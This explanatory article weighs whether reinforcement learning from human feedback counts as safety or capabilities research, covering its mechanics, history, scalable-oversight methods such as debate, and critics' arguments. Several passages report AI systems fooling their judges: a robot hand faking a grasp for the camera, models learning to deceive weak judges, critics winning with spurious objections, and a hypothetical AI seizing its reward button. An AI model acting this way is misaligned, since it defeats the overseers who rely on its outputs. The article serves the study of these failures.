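# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback counts as safety research

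## What RLHF is and why its classification is disputed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People pick the best of two or more outputs from the system. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the system then learns, by trial and error, to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of the method in 2017, having tested it on simulated robots and video games. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, RLHF and closely related methods have been a standard stage in training language models.

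The 2017 researchers presented the method as a step towards AI systems that do what people intend. It also turned out to be a very good way of turning a raw language model into a product, and since about 2022 researchers have disagreed over how to classify such work. Some call it safety research, while others call it capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Still others decline to classify the technique and look instead at the problem each project tries to solve. The classification matters in practice because outsiders judge AI companies partly by how much of their effort goes into safety, and that figure can change a good deal depending on whether it includes RLHF.

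### How the training works

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters to improve its predictions on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model is good at continuing text, which is a different skill from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training the same model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his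 two terms and stopped.

RLHF is one part of post-training, which is all training after pretraining. Most later recipes derive from the one OpenAI used to make the InstructGPT models from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes that process, which involved about 40 contractors.

The contractors began by writing example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface and some of which the contractors wrote themselves. Ouyang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to reproduce these answers token by token, as in pretraining but on much better chosen text.

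For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four outputs yield 6 and nine yield 36. The data are noisy, since two contractors looking at the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time.

From the comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score r. A formula links the scores of two answers, a and b, to the chance that a person prefers a:

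$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(b) - r(a)}}$$

Suppose answer a scores 1.2 and answer b scores 0.2. The exponent is then −1, e to the power −1 is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 73%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the modern method, likens the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how often one will beat the other.

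Training starts from the model's initial scores and adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss. The loss for each human choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. In the example, if the person picked a, the loss is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the person picked b, the loss is −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and the training algorithm changes the parameters more, to bring the two scores closer together or reverse them. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores predict human choices fairly well. When Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups and tested reward models on a group whose choices were not used in training, the models predicted about 70% of the choices correctly.

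The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts for this step, with the reward model's scores replacing the contractors' ratings.

That substitution is what makes the method affordable, and it is also the weak point. A reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores can be badly wrong on answers unlike those. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the 2017 experiments, describe a program learning the video game Pong whose human feedback stopped early. It settled into batting the ball back and forth indefinitely, because the learned reward was higher for that than for winning or losing a point. To limit this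 sort of thing, RLHF on language models maximises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. It is the average, over the answers π gives, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier π is to give each answer than π_ref was. The number β sets how heavily this drift is penalized. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and training has made it ten times as likely as before. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 and the net score is 1.77. With β at 1 the penalty is 2.3 and the net score is −0.3.

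In theory, the model that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r/β), so training reweights answers that the starting model could already have produced, which matters in the argument over capabilities. If the starting model had only two possible answers, equally likely, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2 and β at 1, the ideal trained model would give the better one 73% of the time. An answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero, but a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of text. Training could therefore, in principle, make the model likely to write a good proof that it previously produced once in a billion attempts and so, for practical purposes, could not write.

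### Narrow and broad senses of the term

People use "RLHF" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means reinforcement learning against a reward model that has learned from human comparisons, as in the last step above. In the broad sense, it means any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on an overseer's judgements, whatever the algorithm. The two senses are easily blurred. In rejection sampling, for example, developers have the language model write several answers to a prompt, keep the one that the reward model scores highest, and train the language model to imitate it. This involves no reinforcement learning, yet Lambert lists it as the most basic RLHF technique. He also notes that the term has colloquially come to cover several overlapping approaches, and he treats RLHF as one part of preference training, which includes all post-training that relies on judgements of which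 output is better.

Arguments about RLHF can go wrong unnoticed because the term has a narrow and a broad sense. Someone who says that companies would have managed without RLHF may mean that they would have used another way of learning from ratings. That would be an alternative to RLHF in the narrow sense but still count as RLHF in the broad sense.

Most of the remaining confusion comes from four related methods. The first is instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests with good answers so that it follows instructions. It is also the first step of the InstructGPT recipe, so people sometimes credit RLHF with gains that came from the example answers alone. In instruction tuning, the model learns to copy a given answer one token at a time and never sees a bad answer marked as bad. Preference training uses whole answers and compares better ones with worse ones. Lambert argues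 that this is why the effects of preference training carry over far better to new kinds of task.

Developers can also replace the human judge with another language model, usually one that follows written principles or a marking guide, and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models. It counts as RLHF only in the broad sense, because an AI does the judging, although people still write the principles. Many authors still call it RLHF.

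Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It computes the scores in the comparison formula from the language model's own probabilities. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's current probability of giving it and its probability at the start of training. If β is 1 and the model has become twice as likely to give the chosen answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, the gap between their scores is ln 4, about 1.39, and the formula gives an 80% probability that people prefer the chosen answer. Training raises this probability across all the comparisons. DPO aims at the same objective and uses the same data as the narrow kind of RLHF but is much simpler to run, and it became popular with groups that lacked the resources for the full pipeline.

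Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses the same basic method as RLHF, but the reward comes from an automatic check instead of human preferences, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the known solution. Developers often leave out the drift penalty because such a check is harder to game than a reward model. "Reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are trained this way. For R1, an early example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of graphics-processor time on reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining the underlying model, according to Lambert. Neither sense of RLHF covers this training, since no overseer states a preference, but anyone who calls all reinforcement learning on language models "RLHF" will include it.

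### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Researchers had been training programs on human ratings for years before 2017, mostly in simple settings. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind extended the idea to much harder tasks by having people judge only a small sample of what the program did. Their best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 such choices, made in under an hour. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice in that time, and a reward function that the researchers had spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip.

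On standard tasks the results were more mixed. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robots. It did well at some Atari games and poorly at others, and in Qbert it never got past the first level when it learned from real people. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judge to be grasping it. The researchers fixed that instance by adding visual cues for depth.

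Both companies described this as safety work. OpenAI called the project representative of its safety team's work, and Leike and colleagues introduced it as research in technical AI safety. The scientific paper gives a second motive alongside worries about misaligned goals. Many useful tasks have no reward function that anyone can write down, and a way around that would let researchers apply reinforcement learning to more of them.

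Two years later, OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), training them to continue text in a given style and to summarise. Lambert traces much of the present vocabulary to that paper, including the terms for reward models and the drift penalty. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published a larger study of summarisation. Others used the method for summarising whole books, answering questions using a web browser and general dialogue.

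InstructGPT, which appeared in March 2022, extended RLHF from single tasks to whatever customers asked for. OpenAI's contractors strongly preferred its answers to those of GPT-3. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it said it had trained the chatbot with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently. ChatGPT's success led to a surge of investment in AI, and people also dispute how much RLHF contributed to that surge.

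### Alignment, safety and capabilities

Alignment here means making an AI system do what its developers or users intend. Ouyang and colleagues define it as acting as the user intends, which they spell out as being helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledge that their training aligns GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and they do not claim that it captures human values in general.

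Safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing harm. Some people include work on insulting or biased chatbot answers, while others reserve the term for work on preventing catastrophes, especially people losing control of very capable systems. Capabilities research makes systems better at tasks in general. Alignment overlaps with both but is not the same as either. A chatbot that does exactly what its user intends is aligned with that user, but it is dangerous if the user wants help with a poisoning.

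InstructGPT fits all of these descriptions. Its developers wanted a model that followed intentions, which is alignment by their definition. They had contractors flag violent or sexual content and remarks that denigrated particular groups, which is safety in the broader sense. Customers also got a more useful product. These goals sometimes conflicted. For potentially harmful customer requests, contractors were to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse such requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

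The RLHF pipeline raises the probability of whatever the judges reward. The model will refuse more if they are told to reward polite refusals of dangerous requests, and it will get better at writing programs or advertising copy if they are told to reward correct programs or lively copy. The same code would run in both cases, so a paper that improved the code would help with both.

It is also unclear what counts as a gain in capabilities. Lambert describes the capability gain from preference training as a smaller effect that accompanies the change in style. He has compared a pretrained model to the chassis of a racing car, from which a good team keeps extracting speed all season, meaning that post-training brings out ability the model already has. He reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised one small model's average score on common benchmarks from 35 to 48 by redoing its post-training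 and leaving pretraining mostly untouched. The 13-point gain came from post-training as a whole, so it cannot be credited to RLHF specifically, and he now thinks the comparison probably holds only for lighter training than the leading companies use. A user who gets a correct answer today that they could not get last month has a more capable system, even if the ability was already latent in the model. Someone who cares about which abilities exist at all, and how soon new ones arrive, might reasonably count the same change as small.

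### The safety share

Many claims about how seriously a company takes safety come down to a fraction. The safety share is the part of a company's papers, staff, computing power or money that goes to safety work:

$$\text{safety share} = \frac{\text{safety work}}{\text{all work}}$$

The classification of RLHF can change this fraction a lot because RLHF papers always count in the denominator, and only their place in the numerator is disputed. A hypothetical company might have 200 papers, of which 10 are safety papers by anyone's standard and 14 are about preference training. If preference training does not count as safety, the share is 10/200, or 5%. If it does, the share is 24/200, or 12%. Half credit for each preference-training paper gives 8.5%. The label makes the largest proportional difference for companies that do little other safety work.

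The figure also depends on whether "RLHF" is meant narrowly or broadly. If only 5 of those 14 papers use reinforcement learning against a reward model, and the rest concern DPO or AI feedback, then counting RLHF in the narrow sense as safety gives 7.5%.

Computing power is harder to classify than papers, because most of the processor time used for preference training may be routine production rather than research. Developers put nearly every model they release through some version of this training. If a company counted those hours as safety work, the share of computing power it reported as safety would rise each time it trained another product. If its accounts have a single line for reinforcement learning, that line will also include the hours spent teaching models to solve mathematics and programming problems.

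## The case that RLHF is safety research

Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper and led OpenAI's alignment work on language models until the start of 2021. In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, he explained why he had worked on RLHF and why he still thought he was right to do so.

Christiano's argument starts from a view he has held since 2015. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to train it towards actions that people rate highly. People would rate each action by how much they expect to like its consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Alternatives at the time included trying to write human values down as a formula and trying to define mathematically what it would mean for an AI to accept correction. RLHF is the most straightforward way to do the rating and training.

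Christiano did not expect basic RLHF to be enough. People often cannot tell whether an action will turn out well. A capable system might also behave until it could overpower its overseers, then do so too quickly for anyone to respond. He thinks it very unclear whether these problems become fatal before or after AI has transformed society. But many proposed fixes share RLHF's basic structure, in which a model learns from judgements that are expensive to collect, so he expected work on RLHF to help with them too.

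Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought learning from human feedback was impractical because it would take too much of people's time. Reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody could rate all of that. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. Their reward model made that possible, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did and taking three to five seconds for a typical comparison. This answered the objection for robots and video games. Language took longer, and Christiano says his timetable for it was about two and a half times too optimistic.

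Having a working method also changes what researchers can learn. Those who want to study how an AI might deceive its overseers have to persuade colleagues that the problem is real. That is hard when nobody has built a system that would have it, and harder when existing models still fail in much cruder ways. Christiano thinks safety researchers rely too much on weak arguments about how RLHF will eventually fail, when they could build it and see. He adds that much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed impossibly large amounts of human data, so it was useful to learn whether it did.

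Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replies that people get complicated things working in small steps, and that some of the plans Yudkowsky dismisses are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. In his view, safety researchers who avoided anything that might make AI useful would have little practice at building things when they reached the harder problems.

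Later research supports the argument about building first. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites work measuring how models exploit the errors of a reward model as training continues, and a 2025 finding that RLHF can teach a model to write convincing but wrong answers. Those experiments required a working version of RLHF, but they do not show that safety researchers had to build it. Christiano thinks RLHF was certain to arrive eventually, but he claims that having it earlier gave the harder methods an earlier start. The value of that earlier start depends on how the harder methods have fared.

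### From RLHF to scalable oversight

RLHF relies on a judge who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Jan Leike (2023) argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks models can do, but not of the tasks people can reliably judge. RLHF should start to fail when models can do tasks too difficult for people to judge reliably. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI beyond that point, usually by having other AI systems help with the judging. According to the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike worked on both RLHF and its extension to harder tasks for four years at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI in early 2021, where he took over Christiano's team.

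Most of these methods rely on it being easier to judge a result than to produce one. Someone who could never build a smartphone can still choose a good one, but there are exceptions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) concede in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that checking a yes-or-no answer may be no easier than producing it, although an explanation of the answer is usually easier to check than to produce.

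Their own proposal, recursive reward modelling, repeats the entire RLHF pipeline. People first use ordinary RLHF to train an assistant on tasks they can judge unaided. The assistant then helps them judge a second system on harder tasks, the second system helps with a third, and so on. Leike's example in 2023 was a model that writes a whole code base. No reviewer would find every bug, but a reviewer can check a bug that another model points out, and ordinary RLHF can train that model. The hard part is knowing when to trust the assistant. Leike worried that a model might come to recognise tasks too hard for its current overseers and do as it liked on those.

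The 2018 paper also called for aligned systems to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody would have an incentive to build unaligned ones. A safety method that meets this condition will attract anyone who wants a better product, so RLHF's commercial success cannot by itself show that it was never safety research.

Iterated amplification has less in common with RLHF. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer in one step. For instance, to find where a card ends up after 16 identical shuffles, one can ask where it is after 8, then ask where a card in that position ends up after 8 more. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this on five toy problems. The method needed tens of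 thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split real problems. It also used no reinforcement learning, though the researchers suspected that many important applications would. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification that trains the model by imitation. So Christiano's claim that the harder methods share RLHF's machinery is true of many of them but not all.

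The case clearly holds for debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who won. Winning is the reward, so debate amounts to reinforcement learning from a judge's feedback with an opponent added. Its early appeal was mathematical. If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the size of the problem, an ideal debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomially growing amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check directly. This result does not by itself show that a human judge could supervise systems that solve PSPACE problems, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should centre on learning.

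Christiano recalls that Geoffrey Irving, first author of the original debate paper, joined OpenAI in 2017 wanting to start with RLHF and go beyond it using debate. Irving then started the team that fine-tuned language models on human preferences in 2019. Christiano wanted RLHF on language models partly so that he could build a prototype of amplification. Both men published on their preferred successor to RLHF in 2018, years before there was a product to defend, which suggests that the safety rationale was not an afterthought.

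OpenAI tried a simpler kind of help, in which a model writes critiques of answers for a human judge. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that people found 50% more flaws in summaries, on average, when they had a model's criticisms. Its researchers later used RLHF to train a model to point out flaws in code helpfully, using ChatGPT answers in which people had planted and recorded bugs. Leike, by then at Anthropic, presented the results in a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The trained critic missed far fewer planted bugs, an improvement he estimated was very roughly what 30 times more pretraining compute would bring. But the critic had trained on the same sort of bugs. People deciding whether a program was correct did slightly better on average with the critic's help, but the difference could have been due to chance.

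Leike described another experiment, in which the human judges did better. A model learned to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a small checking model could verify, while a "sneaky" model learned to write wrong solutions that would get past the checker. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became more accurate as this training went on, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers made them less accurate. But the model solved far fewer problems than it could have. No product team would choose that trade for its own sake, so the experiment is easier to classify as safety research than RLHF itself.

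Kenton and colleagues think training on an AI's feedback, as in Constitutional AI, could become a dominant form of post-training for tasks with no answer key. It saves human labour, and it creates a small version of the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve, because the model in training can learn to exploit its AI judge's mistakes.

Weak-to-strong generalisation tests how well a strong model can learn from a weak judge, without improving the judge. A small model learns a task from correct labels on half of the data, then labels the other half, mistakes included. A larger model trains on those labels. If it outperforms the small model, it has learned more about the task than the small model could teach it. In OpenAI's experiments with GPT-4-class models, this happened to a promising degree on a range of language tasks but barely happened on reward modelling, the task of predicting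 which answer people will prefer. Leike took that as some evidence that RLHF will not scale once models become more capable than their human raters, though he cautioned that a small model is a poor stand-in for a person. Research that began with RLHF had produced evidence of its limits, as Christiano had hoped building it would.

### Where the harder methods stand

For several years, debate had more theory than results behind it. Kenton and colleagues recount that the first experiments, with human debaters in 2022, did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Results in 2024 were better when the debaters had information the judge lacked, and otherwise mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared four oversight games. Debate did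 best for a given gap in Elo rating between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then used debate for training, as its inventors had intended. They gave a Gemini model hard mathematics problems and had a weaker Gemini model judge its solutions. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, not in training. In the comparison run, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate run, the same model also played a critic attacking the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

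Without the critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to fool the judge. With the critic, accuracy peaked higher and stayed there through many more training steps. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without debate and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to the imperfect judge. The researchers reasonably care more about the stability, since in real use nobody would have an answer key to show when to stop training.

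Getting this result required a limit on length. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured. Capping critiques at 150 words fixed this but also limited what an honest critic could explain. Kenton and colleagues think that training through debate will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers add restrictions of this kind. They also discuss a separate 2026 study in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate is also unnecessary for mathematics problems with known answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate against recursive reward modelling for AI agents in commercial use.

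Some evidence now shows that a descendant of RLHF can reduce one of RLHF's own faults, which is much of what Christiano argued would happen. This evidence came later than he expected. He had thought that debate and methods that break questions into parts would start giving interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he says the models needed to be about a hundred times larger. Most of the follow-up work did not go well even on GPT-3. He regards this as the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, since safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent those years on approaches better suited to small models.

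This concession weakens the case for doing RLHF early much more than the case that the harder methods need RLHF. Debate in 2026 does use reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts. But meanwhile, RLHF's most visible products were InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Christiano still thinks starting early was worthwhile, partly because he estimates it sped up AI development by only a few days.

### Human feedback in a larger plan

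OpenAI's 2022 statement, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, presents RLHF as the first of three stages. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, then train models that help people evaluate other models, and finally train models to do alignment research. As evidence for the first stage, the statement cites InstructGPT, which people preferred to a pretrained model 100 times its size. Fine-tuning it took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. The three did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, but they called it "a core building block" of the proposals they were most excited about.

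OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and doubted that anyone would find one easily. In the last stage of its plan, it therefore hoped to build a system that could do alignment research better and faster than people, who would mostly review the results. By 2024 Leike was describing the target as a system slightly smarter than its makers and aligned well enough for them to trust its work.

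The case then depends on people being able to recognise good alignment research. In his 2023 talk, Leike argued as a fallback that if reviewing such research were no easier than doing it, human researchers could not convince one another either, and the field would be in serious trouble anyway. That is true, but it does not address the worry he had just raised, that an AI trained on people's approval would have an incentive to write proposals that look good but contain flaws no reviewer can find. Human researchers also make mistakes, but they are not trained on millions of examples of what reviewers will accept.

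The 2022 statement acknowledges that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use. It also says that the hardest parts of alignment may be unrelated to the training signal, but that a good signal will still be necessary.

The case for counting RLHF as safety research depends largely on whether learning from human judgements could lead to aligned AI. Christiano accepts that if it cannot, most of the benefits he claims for RLHF are not real. He disputes that premise, arguing that nearly all the arguments for failure apply to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond. He also regards it as an open empirical question whether models will learn to hide their real aims despite simple countermeasures. He thinks the existing arguments show that this is plausible but could not justify being 90% confident rather than 50%.

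### Whether RLHF hides problems

Some safety researchers object that RLHF makes dangerous systems look safe. Training removes the bad behaviour that human judges notice but leaves bad behaviour that looks fine to them. If the visible faults are symptoms of a deeper problem, removing them makes the problem harder to study. It may also give developers a false sense of security and take away the pressure to look for a proper fix.

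On the research side, Christiano argues convincingly that nobody has to study only the polished model. Researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He thinks RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures that matter most, in which a model misleads the people judging it. Kenton and colleagues' experiment takes this approach, using an answer key to expose a model that learns to fool a weak judge.

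His answer about incentives is that visible faults would not have forced anyone to find a deep fix, because developers would have patched them by cruder means or turned to RLHF later, when it was easier. This is persuasive as a claim about what companies would have done, and a good reason not to blame RLHF research for the lack of deeper solutions.

This argument does less to answer the worry about false security. Cruder patches would also have made models look better than they were, so RLHF may not have made things worse than the alternative. But a company deciding whether to release a model still has to judge a system trained to satisfy judges. Its researchers can examine versions without RLHF training, but most customers and regulators cannot. Good behaviour after RLHF is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, particularly if the testers look for the same things as the people whose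 ratings trained it. Work on RLHF can still be safety research, but these limits are a reason not to treat a model's good behaviour as proof that the research succeeded.

### What Christiano does not claim

Christiano's defence is narrower than people sometimes assume. He denies that improving or studying RLHF is automatically alignment work, or even that it does more good than harm by default. He thinks each project needs an argument that it helps with an important failure, including his own preferred follow-ups, such as better ways of combining human and AI feedback. He expects those follow-ups to make AI more useful and so to face the same objections as the original work, and he only tentatively thinks they do more good than harm.

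Christiano is keenest on work such as making models reliable where a single failure would be very harmful, or where developers cannot train on the situations the model will meet. He also wants ways to get correct answers from models on questions that human judges cannot easily assess, where no later result will reveal a mistake. He wants researchers to look for cases where a model apparently knows something and does not tell its users, and to build small, controlled examples of models that behave well only until they can get away with misbehaving. A technique that trained an equally good chatbot from half as many human comparisons would improve RLHF, but under Christiano's test it would count as alignment research only if someone could say which important failure it helped to fix.

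## The case that RLHF is capabilities work

Anything that makes RLHF cheaper or more effective helps a company that sells language models, whether or not the company worries about safety. Some critics conclude from this that RLHF was never safety research. Others conclude that it did harm, or that people worried about catastrophe should have left it to someone else. A single comment often mixes these conclusions, but they should be kept separate, because safety research can be harmful or pointless and still be safety research.

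### The commercial argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of this dispute took place, replied to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). For two years he had argued that RLHF removes commercialisation bottlenecks, the obstacles that stop a company from selling a model it has already built. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been controlling what they said, including keeping them from saying controversial things. Developers can also try to control a chatbot by training it on written example answers, but Habryka expected good examples to be much harder to produce than human feedback and to give less precise control.

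He also regarded RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He therefore attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it, along with most of the race that followed between Google and Microsoft, which he estimated brought in around $10 billion of extra investment. If that is right, even a company with no interest in safety had good reason to pay for RLHF.

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. He attributed its success mainly to its free, convenient chat window and to the public not having noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He had seen comparisons of an earlier OpenAI model tuned without reinforcement learning and a later one trained with RLHF, and judged the difference real but modest.

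That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Commenters on the same essay pointed out that OpenAI seems to have tuned the earlier model on the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. This is RLHF in the broad sense, so the comparison provides evidence on whether companies needed reinforcement learning but little evidence on whether they needed human ratings. The two models may also have differed in their underlying data.

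Habryka thought he had better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for its hostility to users. He called it economically unviable and predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF. He was relying on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, using the next best method.

Christiano also argued that someone else would have developed RLHF. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also had safety motives and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was a commercial bottleneck. As evidence, Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano. The only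 other lab he could think of with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Christiano compared holding back a useful method like RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. The comparison works only if more useful AI is mostly a good thing, which Habryka doubts. Christiano conceded that safety-motivated people might have done harm by helping to train language models at all, a charge he found more interesting than the one about RLHF.

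Even if Habryka is right about all of this and RLHF did harm, it could still be safety research, since a method could make each AI system safer and also bring in the money for more dangerous ones. His argument does matter for the safety share. If a company would have spent the money on RLHF anyway, for profit, outsiders can't learn from that spending how much the company cares about safety, so someone could accept that RLHF is safety research and still leave it out of a measure of commitment.

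### Whether RLHF helps to specify what people want

Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that would lead a system to do what people want if the system pursued it well. In a LessWrong discussion in late 2022, one critic argued that RLHF makes no progress on this problem. The critic described RLHF as reinforcement learning with a person pressing the reward button, which leaves open when to press it. Animal trainers, the critic argued, have always done the same with food. The critic thought the engineering needed to make this work on large models was in some sense an advance, but that it changed nothing important.

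The critic cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had used rewards of this kind to illustrate the problem years before. In one example, people teach an AI what happiness is by showing it pictures of smiling faces, but the pictures do not rule out filling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky also expected a reward button to work well as long as the AI could not outwit the person holding it. After that, the AI would have a reason to behave well only until it could seize the button.

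Charlie Steiner argued that RLHF and its successors, amplification and debate, all reward claims that people find convincing and palatable, whether or not the claims are true. According to *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, people also cannot give good enough feedback fast enough.

A defender in the LessWrong discussion offered the 2017 backflip as a counterexample, because a hand-written reward had produced a clumsier flip. The critic replied that by this standard every advance in AI solves an alignment problem. Making a model bigger would solve the problem of getting it to pretend to be Barack Obama, and attaching it to a robot would solve the problem of getting it to fold towels.

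The retort works against loose uses of the word "alignment", but the cases differ. A bigger model can do something the smaller one couldn't, whereas the robot was already physically able to do an elegant backflip, and the difficulty was telling it what one looks like. RLHF got round that difficulty for something people can recognise but struggle to define, which is a small part of the specification problem.

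Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave the most useful reply when he pointed out that earlier reward functions, such as those for Go, StarCraft and Atari games, would go wrong if heavily optimised in any setting complex enough to allow bad outcomes. Learned rewards can be optimised further before they go wrong. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, which mostly lists the method's failings, includes his point among the reasons to value RLHF.

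The critic still denied that RLHF was new, since people had always been able to give rewards directly, but did count debate as real progress. Ngo thought they would agree that better RLHF and debate could each increase how much optimisation a reward can withstand. They disagreed about whether the increase would come close to what was needed to automate most alignment research.

An example of how a reward can fail under optimisation appears in the comments on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A researcher who writes as davidad had argued there that filtering, which leaves the model unchanged and picks out the answers that score well, is safer than reinforcement learning. Raters tend to prefer made-up answers that sound impressive to "I don't know". In text from the web,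 sounding well reasoned goes along with being right to some extent, and filtering keeps that link. Reinforcement learning can break it, because it rewards whatever wins approval.

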